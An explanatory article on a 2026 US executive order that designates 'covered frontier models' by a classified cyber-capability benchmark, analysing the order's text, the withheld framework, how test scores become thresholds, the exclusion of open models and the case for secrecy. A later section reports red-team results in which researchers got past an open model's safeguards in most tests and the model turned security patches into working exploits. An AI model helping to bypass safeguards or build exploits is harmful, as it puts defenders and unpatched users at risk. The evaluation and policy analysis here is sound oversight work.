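# Classified capability benchmarks as a basis for designating frontier AI models

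## The 2026 US order and the designation it created

A classified capability benchmark is a government test of what an AI model can do, with tasks, methods or scores that only people with security clearance may see. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs US security agencies to measure AI models' hacking ability with such a benchmark, set a threshold, and designate the models that reach it as "covered frontier models". The government has published neither the test nor the threshold. It has also withheld a companion document, which was complete by August 1, 2026, on how developers and officials are to deal with each other over these models.

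The order followed a scare about Mythos, a model the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, names that announcement as the trigger. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies under him, not a statute, and Congress passed no law to accompany this one.

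### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The Center for American Progress calls the term "a moving relative benchmark", because a model that led the field last year may be ordinary now. The Center counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. In a hacking benchmark, a task might be to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which a model enters a legal category, and a designation is the official decision that a particular model has entered it. An agency sets one threshold for all models and may later move it, but it designates models one at a time.

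Information is classified when an authorised official has marked it as likely to damage national security if disclosed. A person needs a clearance and a work-related reason to see it. Many government documents are unclassified but unpublished, so a document that isn't public is not necessarily classified.

The order sets out a procedure for defining "covered frontier model" but does not define the term itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the definition among the details that the order leaves open.

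### Who builds the test and who decides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, creates the designation and gave the departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War 60 days to carry it out. War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which handles civilian cyber defence. All three departments must consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, the president's science and technology assistant, and the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST.

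Section 3(a) directs the departments to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" that assesses the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model should receive the designation. They are to share "such assessments" with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NSA director makes "such a determination" and must consult the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. NIST has a consulting role in building the process but is not among those the NSA director must consult on the determination.

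The preceding sentence calls only for a threshold to be determined, so on the most literal reading of "such a determination", the NSA director sets the threshold and the order leaves open who decides whether each model meets it. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, instead says that the NSA director will make the designations. Section 3(b) lends this some support, because it has developers approaching the government to find out whether their particular models qualify. The NSA probably does both jobs in practice. But the text does not settle whether a developer who thinks the threshold is in the wrong place should take its complaint to the same official as a developer who thinks its model fell below the threshold.

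In the order, "classified" describes the benchmarking process. Whether it also covers the threshold depends on whether determining the threshold is part of that process or a separate task, and the wording allows either reading. In August, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* stated without qualification that the threshold is also classified and that the government will share it only as appropriate. Officials may well treat it that way, but the sharing clause mentions assessments, which most naturally means test results. A developer could receive its model's results under that clause without learning the threshold.

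The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a classified process "against which industry may assess their models", which sounds as though companies could run the test themselves. Section 3 of the order has no such wording, and where the two documents differ, the signed order directs the agencies.

Cooley also drew attention to the word "maintain". An agency that has to maintain a benchmark can revise it, presumably to keep up with advances in frontier models. The firm contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for its risk tiers. So a developer may not be able to see the threshold for designation, and the threshold may have changed since the developer last received any information.

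### The voluntary framework and the 30 days

Section 3(b) directs the departments to design, together with AI developers, a voluntary framework with three parts.

Under section 3(b)(i), a developer can approach the government to determine whether a model still under development meets the designation. Section 3 sets no deadline or required form for the government's answer, and it has no procedure for asking officials to reconsider.

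Under 3(b)(ii), the developer can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days, before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The terms of access protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders. Under 3(b)(iii), the developer and the government together select the trusted partners, organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, another law firm's note, points out that the order has no criteria for choosing them.

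The Congressional Research Service kept to the order's wording on the 30 days, but much of the press described the period differently. Breaking Defense (2026) described early access for the government and selected partners "for 30 days prior to publication". Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, wrote that the government would assess models for up to 30 days before release, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that companies would share previews before public release.

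Suppose a developer gives the government a covered model on September 1 and plans to give it to a group of banks and utilities on October 1. That uses up the 30 days, but the public launch could come on October 2 or in December, because section 3 has no rule about it. The order limits how long the government can have the model before the other partners, but not how long the partners can have it before the public. It therefore sets no maximum delay for a launch, although the news reports alone would suggest a maximum of one month. It is also unclear whether the 30 days include the initial test. They apply to access to covered models, and a model is covered only after someone has determined that it is, which presumably also requires access.

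The order uses the category in one other place. Section 2(c)(iii) directs Homeland Security to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A designation therefore marks a model as dangerous and also as something defenders should have. This makes sense for hacking ability, since exploiting a flaw and patching it both start with finding it.

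### The two disclaimers

Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A developer that never submits a model does not violate the order, which contains no penalties.

However, the disclaimer governs only how to read section 3. Section 5(a) preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access.

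Under Section 5(c), the order does not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that a party could enforce against the United States. Most executive orders end with this clause or a similar one. A developer unhappy with a designation, or with the lack of one, therefore cannot sue on the basis of the order alone and would need a claim under a statute or the Constitution.

### What people have reported about the framework

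An unnamed White House official told Axios that the departments' framework was complete by the deadline, and added that the government does not have to "broadcast" a document just because it is unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed people as saying that the White House does not intend to publish the framework. The government has since had to list the records it is withholding, as part of a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request agency records. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account of that list by the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31, 2026.

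The contents of those seven pages are known only from unnamed sources, many of whom described White House briefings for companies on August 4. According to sources in the fullest account, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The developer of a closed-source model keeps it on its own computers and lets customers use it remotely. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can download and run it. The sources also said that neither "state of the art" nor a national security risk is clearly defined.

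The framework excludes open models and reportedly includes an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts them after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the same exclusion for POLITICO, citing three people familiar with the policy who said it focused on top-tier products from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The second newsroom's report adds some support, but both newsrooms' sources were describing the same briefing and may be the same people.

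Axios is the only source for the other details. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, only certain employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who had access. (It is not clear whether these are the government's employees, the developer's or both.) Various administration officials would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to send models as close as possible to the version they meant to release. This makes technical sense because further training can change what a model can do, but it also means the review happens when a delay is most damaging to the developer.

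If these reports are right, the framework and the order describe slightly different categories. The order's only criterion is a score for cyber capability, so an open model that hacked as well as Mythos would meet it but fall outside the framework's category. The gap has a practical explanation. A voluntary scheme for examining models before release can do little about a model that has already been widely downloaded, or about a foreign developer that doesn't want to take part. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, one of the few people to comment by name, as saying that this "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese open models Kimi K3 and Qwen. The framework also adds the condition "state of the art", which compares a model with others, so a model could keep the same test score and drop out of the category when rivals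 overtook it. Nobody outside the process can say which wording officials follow when the two conflict.

Accounts also differ on how much the leading companies knew in advance. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, published on the day of the briefing, cited people familiar with the plans who said that those three companies and Meta had yet to see the details. Both reports can be true if the final text differed from the draft. Companies without an invitation had seen neither the draft nor the final text.

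The evidence about the trusted partners is firmer. The list of withheld records that Bot Mutiny summarised includes 28 items, nearly all of them emails, in which officials told AI companies which partners had clearance for early access to a covered model. The government says it withheld them because it derived the partners from confidential customer lists that it had received. So the pool seems to consist, at least in part, of organisations that were already buying from the developer. The records run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were approving partners more than a month before the framework existed. The earliest is dated one day before OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The list does not name the models, so the connection is a guess, though a reasonable one. Officials drew up the list in October, so they may have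 applied the label "covered model" in hindsight.

### Where the idea came from

Most parts of the order have precedents from the Biden administration, although the White House fact sheet contrasts it with President Joe Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), created a category called the "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), be trained on broad data, and be useful across a wide range of settings. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of the listed examples was powerful offensive hacking through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A model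 with such capabilities qualified even if it had safeguards against their use. The same order had NIST begin work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, including in cybersecurity. The definition was public, so anyone could form a view on whether a given model met it, although "high levels of performance" was no more exact than "state of the art".

A year later, the White House's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI introduced classified testing. Section 3.3 directed the AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, to lead voluntary unclassified testing of frontier models before release and to be the industry's main point of contact. Other agencies were to add voluntary classified testing in their own fields. For cyber, the memorandum gave the NSA 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of models' capacity to detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats. The tests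 had to assess how far AI systems, if misused, could speed up offensive operations.

This is recognisably an early form of the benchmark in section 3(a), which came a year and a half later, but the testing provisions set no score at which a model's legal status changed. Agencies had to send their results to the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified material. If an agency found that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute was the primary channel for telling the developer. The 2026 order added a threshold and a category to the classified test and moved the decision from a civilian standards body to the NSA.

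Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, but voluntary testing continued through NIST, which had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026) relayed a CNN report of a draft of the new order with a 90-day review window, three times as long as in the final order. According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), the White House abruptly pulled an earlier version when technology executives had already assembled for the signing.

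### Timeline

- **October 30, 2023.** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **October 24, 2024.** The national security memorandum directs the NSA to develop classified cyber testing of AI models.
- **January 20, 2025.** Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- **April 2026.** Anthropic announces Mythos.
- **May 5, 2026.** NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).
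- **June 2, 2026.** Trump signs Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register publishes it on June 5.
- **June 12, 2026.** The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.
- **June 26, 2026.** OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to selected partners only. On July 8 Axios reports that the administration has cleared a broad launch.
- **July 31, 2026.** Date on the seven-page framework, one day before the deadline.
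- **August 4, 2026.** White House staff brief companies on the framework.
- **September 1, 2026.** The nonprofit Protect Democracy sues for the framework and related records, as it explains in Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).
- **September 15, 2026.** Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports a first government response of 132 pages, which in his words reveals the framework "very partly".
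- **October 30, 2026.** The government tells Protect Democracy that it is withholding the framework and 29 other records in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides had struck an agreement in September.
- **November 6, 2026.** Bot Mutiny reports finding no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding.

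## How a test score becomes a legal threshold

The NSA's benchmark is secret, but other government testers, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), publish the results of similar tests. Their reports let readers follow the steps from a test to a category. Someone has to choose which ability to measure, pick the tasks, decide how much help the model gets, score the results, set a cut-off and decide when to test again. Executive Order 14409 leaves all these decisions to the agencies, and a different choice at almost any step can change which models qualify.

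### The ability and the tasks

The order asks for a test of "advanced cyber capabilities", which could mean several skills. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then build an exploit that uses it, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* Inside a large organisation, the attacker also has to move between machines. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks for that article and found that they mostly measure exploit-building. An agency that relied on existing tests could therefore overlook a model whose main strength was finding weaknesses.

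Testers mostly use three formats. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In an exploit-development test, the tester gives the model a known flaw to turn into a working attack. A cyber range is a simulated network that the model attacks step by step.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results for several models on two benchmarks. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, and the score is the percentage solved. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. It can capture up to 16 flags, for steps ranging from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the percentage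 of all available flags captured.

| Model | Developer | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Z.ai | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |

If an agency set a cut-off of 50% on these tests, only Mythos Preview would qualify on ExploitBench. On CTF-Archive, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would qualify, with GPT-5.5 scoring higher. Opus 4.8 would miss the CTF-Archive cut-off by 1.6 points, but the standard error (the figure after the ± sign, which gives the typical size of a chance deviation) is almost twice that margin. CAISI's data are therefore too imprecise to establish whether Opus 4.8 belongs above or below the cut-off.

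An agency could instead combine several benchmarks, as CAISI does for its charts using item response theory, a method from exam marking. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model succeeds with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. With this method, testers can compare models that took different sets of tasks. However, the mix of tasks determines what "ability" means, and refitting the statistics with new models or tasks can shift old scores. A developer would also find a cut-off on θ harder to interpret than one set at "half the tasks".

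The meaning of a score also depends on how realistic the tasks are. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark from a commercial testing lab, uses real phones, databases and networks with their normal defences, and the lab neither plants flaws nor tells the model where to look. A score of 50% on FrontierCyber would be much more alarming than 50% on a range without defenders.

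### How much help the model gets

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. A model's measured score can understate its ability.

Much of the effort depends on the budget, which testers count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the tests behind AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress near the token limit, and AISI expected it would have got further with a bigger budget.

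In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI deliberately allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. The low cap made models from different years comparable, and without it the newest models solved so much that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time. A security agency that wants to know the worst a model could do would presumably choose a much larger budget. But a 50% threshold at 2.5 million tokens is a different rule from a 50% threshold at 100 million, and a developer who knew only the percentage would not know which one applied.

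*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short summary of research on this measure, reports a more dramatic increase. Rerunning the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, with 10 million tokens, raised its time horizon at 50% reliability from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. The summary gives little detail on the method, so the exact size of the increase should be treated with some caution, but its direction agrees with AISI's results.

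Small changes in prompting can also affect scores. When CAISI tested models on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that does little more than specify the answer format, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. That wasn't a hacking test, but it suggests how much a few lines of text can matter. Scores on the same benchmark can also differ between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of July 8 and 24% two weeks later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which has no explanation for the difference.

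Testers also have to decide whether to leave on a model's safeguards, the filters and refusals that stop ordinary customers from using it to hack. For the capability scores above, CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off. This is sensible if the worry is that someone will steal the model or get around the filters. But the scores then apply to a version the public can't use, and they would probably be far lower with the safeguards on.

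### The score and the cut-off

The joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much depends on the scoring method. Kimi K3 captured 32% of the flags on ExploitBench, a moderate score, but never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts. It would therefore exceed a 50% threshold based on steps but fall short of one based on completed attacks. Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the order, would also have fallen short of the second threshold when AISI first tested it.

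A scorer could also count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) says Irregular reported one of its results this way, with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, completing 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. A good argument for this rule is that an attacker may need to succeed only once. If a model finishes an attack in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, ten tries give it a 65% chance of at least one success. But scores rise with the number of attempts, so the rule has to specify that number.

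No natural line separates a dangerous score from a harmless one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk are "inherently difficult" to set, partly because today's advanced capability may become routine defensive practice. An agency could base the cut-off on the score of a model that has already caused concern, or on the skill of a human professional. Either way, officials who set the cut-off after testing the current models know which companies it will cover.

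### A worked example

Suppose a test has 200 independent tasks and a cut-off of 50%, and a model has a true success rate of 48%, meaning that it would solve 48% of such tasks in the long run. Its score on any particular 200 tasks will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.48 × 0.52 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The cut-off is therefore only 0.57 standard deviations above the true rate. If 100 solved tasks are enough to qualify, an exact binomial calculation gives the model a 31% chance of entering the category, even though its true rate is below the cut-off.

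Now suppose that engineers give the same model better tools, such as a debugger and a way to keep notes, and its true rate rises to 55%. The cut-off is now 1.42 standard deviations below the true rate, and the model qualifies about 92% of the time. Designation has gone from unlikely to very likely, even though the model's weights have not changed.

These numbers are close to those in real tests. For a model that scores 48.4% on 285 tasks, the same formula gives a standard error of 2.96 points, and CAISI published 3.0 for Opus 4.8. The assumption that tasks are independent is more doubtful. All 41 ExploitBench flaws are in one piece of software, V8, so a model that happens to handle V8 well will do better on most of them. When tasks resemble each other, chance affects the score more than the formula implies.

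An agency could reduce the role of chance by changing the decision rule. The table lists the approximate probability of designation under several rules, assuming each retest uses 200 fresh tasks.

| Rule for designation | True rate 48% | True rate 55% |
|---|---|---|
| One test, score of at least 50% | 30% | 92% |
| Two tests, combined score of at least 50% | 21% | 98% |
| At least 50% on either of two tests | 50% | 99% |
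| At least 50% on both of two tests | 9% | 85% |
| One test, lower confidence bound above 50% | under 1% | 30% |
| One test, upper confidence bound above 50% | 92% | over 99% |

Combining two tests reduces mistakes for both models, while the other retesting rules mostly reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other. Who can request a retest also matters. If a developer could have its model tested three times and keep the lowest score, a model with a true rate of 55% would escape designation about one time in five. Repeating the same 200 tasks would help less than using new ones, because it averages out random variation between the model's attempts but not variation from the agency's choice of tasks.

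A confidence bound is one end of the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a score. With 200 tasks, the 95% range extends about 7 points on either side of the score. An agency that required the lower bound to exceed 50% would in effect designate only models that scored about 57% or more, which would protect developers from wrongful designation. Using the upper bound instead would lower the effective cut-off to about 43%, which would protect the public from missed models. The choice between the two depends on which mistake is worse, which is not a statistical question.

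With a buffer zone, the agency would run more tests before deciding on a model that scored near the line. If the zone ran from 45% to 55%, a model with a true rate of 48% would need further testing about 78% of the time and would be designated immediately only 2% of the time. The drawback is the cost of the further tests. To reduce this model's chance of wrongful designation to 5% at a plain 50% cut-off, the agency would need about 1,700 independent tasks, many times more than CAISI or AISI used in these evaluations.

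None of these rules accounts for the model's tools. The rise from 48% to 55% is a real change in what the model can do with its tools, and a larger test would only measure both rates more precisely. An agency has to either specify the tools in advance or commit to testing with the best available. If it tests with the best available, a model's status can change whenever someone writes better software tools for it.

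This also affects when to retest. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later version from the same line of training). It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3, and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, that no model had solved before. The change from 3 to 6 proves little on its own, because 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. A rule that required retesting only when a developer announced a new model would not have covered the newer checkpoint.

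### Three kinds of threshold

A legislature can avoid most of these problems by using a compute threshold instead of a capability test. A compute threshold sets a cutoff for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, uses a threshold of 10^26. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, without giving anyone access to the model.

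Compute is only a proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, examined the threshold of 10^26 training operations in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. They knew of no research finding that models above that threshold were particularly likely to be capable of catastrophe. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. It relied on inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers, which a count of training operations leaves out. Ball and Ramakrishnan also raised questions about what counts as training, such as whether a failed run that engineers restart counts twice and whether the computing power used to generate artificial training data counts at all.

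An absolute capability threshold is a fixed level of performance, such as solving half of a given set of tasks. The order's classified benchmark seems meant to set this kind of threshold. A relative threshold compares a model with its rivals. An example is "state of the art", a phrase that sources reported from the unpublished framework.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. SB 53 counts further training towards its compute total, but this may add little. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that further training made up 10–20% of a model's training compute in 2025, and expected that share to grow. A compute threshold would therefore often treat the old and new versions alike. Under an absolute score threshold,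 the improvement would count if someone tested the new version, while under a relative one it would matter only if the new version came close to the leading models.

**A cheaper model with better tools.** Compute thresholds miss the capability a model gains from better tools, because adding tools requires no training. Vinh Nguyen, in his section of Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, argued that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated tests could become a potent weapon inside an automated system. He wanted the designation to cover the whole system, including its tools and data. That would match the danger better, but customers can add tools the developer has never seen, so it is hard to say whose system the agency should test. Low prices make the problem worse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates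 that a full attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far per attempt, but an attacker could run about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

A relative threshold, unlike an absolute one, requires ranking the models, and different tests rank them differently. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's pass rates on expert-level tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, but on The Last Ones GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts at the time, against 3 for Mythos Preview. If "state of the art" meant the single best model, the designation would depend on which test officials looked at. It more likely means a group near the top, in which case someone has to decide where the group ends. Sources told Axios that many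 companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, but did not say how far behind a system would have to be.

**The frontier moves within months.** In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate that would make it about six times longer after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. A fixed threshold, whether of compute or capability, would soon cover many ordinary models. This has already happened with The Last Ones. No model had finished it before Mythos Preview, but by July four publicly released closed models had, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Nguyen worried that too broad a category would exhaust the few people able to do the evaluations. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant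 to last for years "are saturated in months".

A relative threshold keeps the category small as the frontier moves, but it drops models that are still just as dangerous. A hospital with unpatched software is as vulnerable to Mythos Preview after a better model comes out as it was before. An absolute threshold, revised when defences improve, therefore seems a better starting point for a scheme to protect infrastructure. Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace model-based triggers with regulation of large developers, such as those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. They thought that a rule that applies only once models have clearly dangerous abilities comes too late to help governments prepare. That objection is weaker for hacking in 2026, because testers can already measure hacking ability, but it still applies to dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

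### The exclusion of open models

The framework reportedly excludes open models, whatever their score. How much this matters depends on how far they trail closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) estimates the gap for Epoch AI using an index that combines cyber benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the scores. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the leaders in October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171.

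The estimate is fairly rough. Mantell and Stewart warned that some scores come from only a few tests, and the index leans towards exploit-building. AISI's July comparison used its ranges and 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each task. It put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. AISI's newer results, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggest that the gap has broadly held. On three new ranges, an open model whose weights came out in November performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June. The evidence therefore supports a lag of roughly half a year, but not a precise number of months.

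Excluding open models would change little under a relative threshold, since a model half a year behind the leaders would rarely count as state of the art anyway. The exclusion would matter a great deal under an absolute threshold. If officials set the threshold at the level of the best closed models in one spring, open models would probably cross it before the end of the year, and the framework would not cover them.

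Those models would also arrive with weaker protections. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also found weak safeguards in the previous version, GLM-5.2, which never refused on ten exploit-building tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a more practical demonstration, in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release.

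A pre-release review can do little about open models. The best argument for excluding them is that designating closed models still gives defenders a head start of about six months to find and patch flaws before similar abilities become available to everyone. The 30-day government review would use up part of that time unless officials and the developer were fixing flaws during it.

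## What is kept secret, and the case for secrecy

The US scheme has seven main parts that officials could publish, and the public can currently see none of them. The executive order clearly classifies only two, the tasks in the hacking test and the method for running it. Defenders of the secrecy usually argue that publishing a hacking test would help America's adversaries. That is a good argument for hiding the tasks, but a much weaker one for withholding most of the other parts.

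### The seven parts

| Part | Does the order classify it? | Who outside government may have it | What publication would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Yes | Probably nobody | The flaws and attack techniques in the test |
| Method | Yes | Probably nobody | The tools, budget and scoring rules |
| Threshold | Unclear | Developers, if officials choose to share it | How much hacking ability officials consider dangerous |
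| A model's score | Probably, but officials may share it | The model's developer | How well a particular model hacks |
| A model's designation | Not mentioned | The developer and its trusted partners | Which models reached the threshold |
| Framework text | No | Companies that officials briefed | The definitions and the terms of the review |
| List of trusted partners | No | Participating developers | Which organisations get early access |

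Officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its own model performed, as Breaking Defense pointed out. It isn't clear who decides what is appropriate. The order makes three departments jointly responsible for sharing. In a letter accompanying his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read the order as leaving the choice to the NSA director.

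The order does not classify the last three parts in the table, but officials have withheld them too. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models were covered or who the trusted partners were. TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that do know what the framework contains. These companies compete with each other, and several employ many thousands of people.

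Even companies' participation is partly secret. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies in talks with the agency or disclose whether any had given it an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

### Real flaws and government techniques

A realistic hacking test may contain information an attacker could use. If a task relies on a flaw that the software's maker hasn't fixed, anyone who reads the task learns about the flaw. If the NSA based a task on how its own operators break into foreign networks, the task would show foreign governments what to look for. Hickok (2026) criticizes the scheme in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts a version of this argument, writing that classification stops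 adversaries from working out "which exploits the government can and can't detect".

But the agency could avoid using live flaws. ExploitBench uses flaws that already have patches, and AISI built an artificial company network for The Last Ones. An attacker would gain little if either test leaked. Section 2(d) of the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) also sets up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. An agency that left a flaw unpatched in ordinary commercial software because it made a good test question would be working against that effort.

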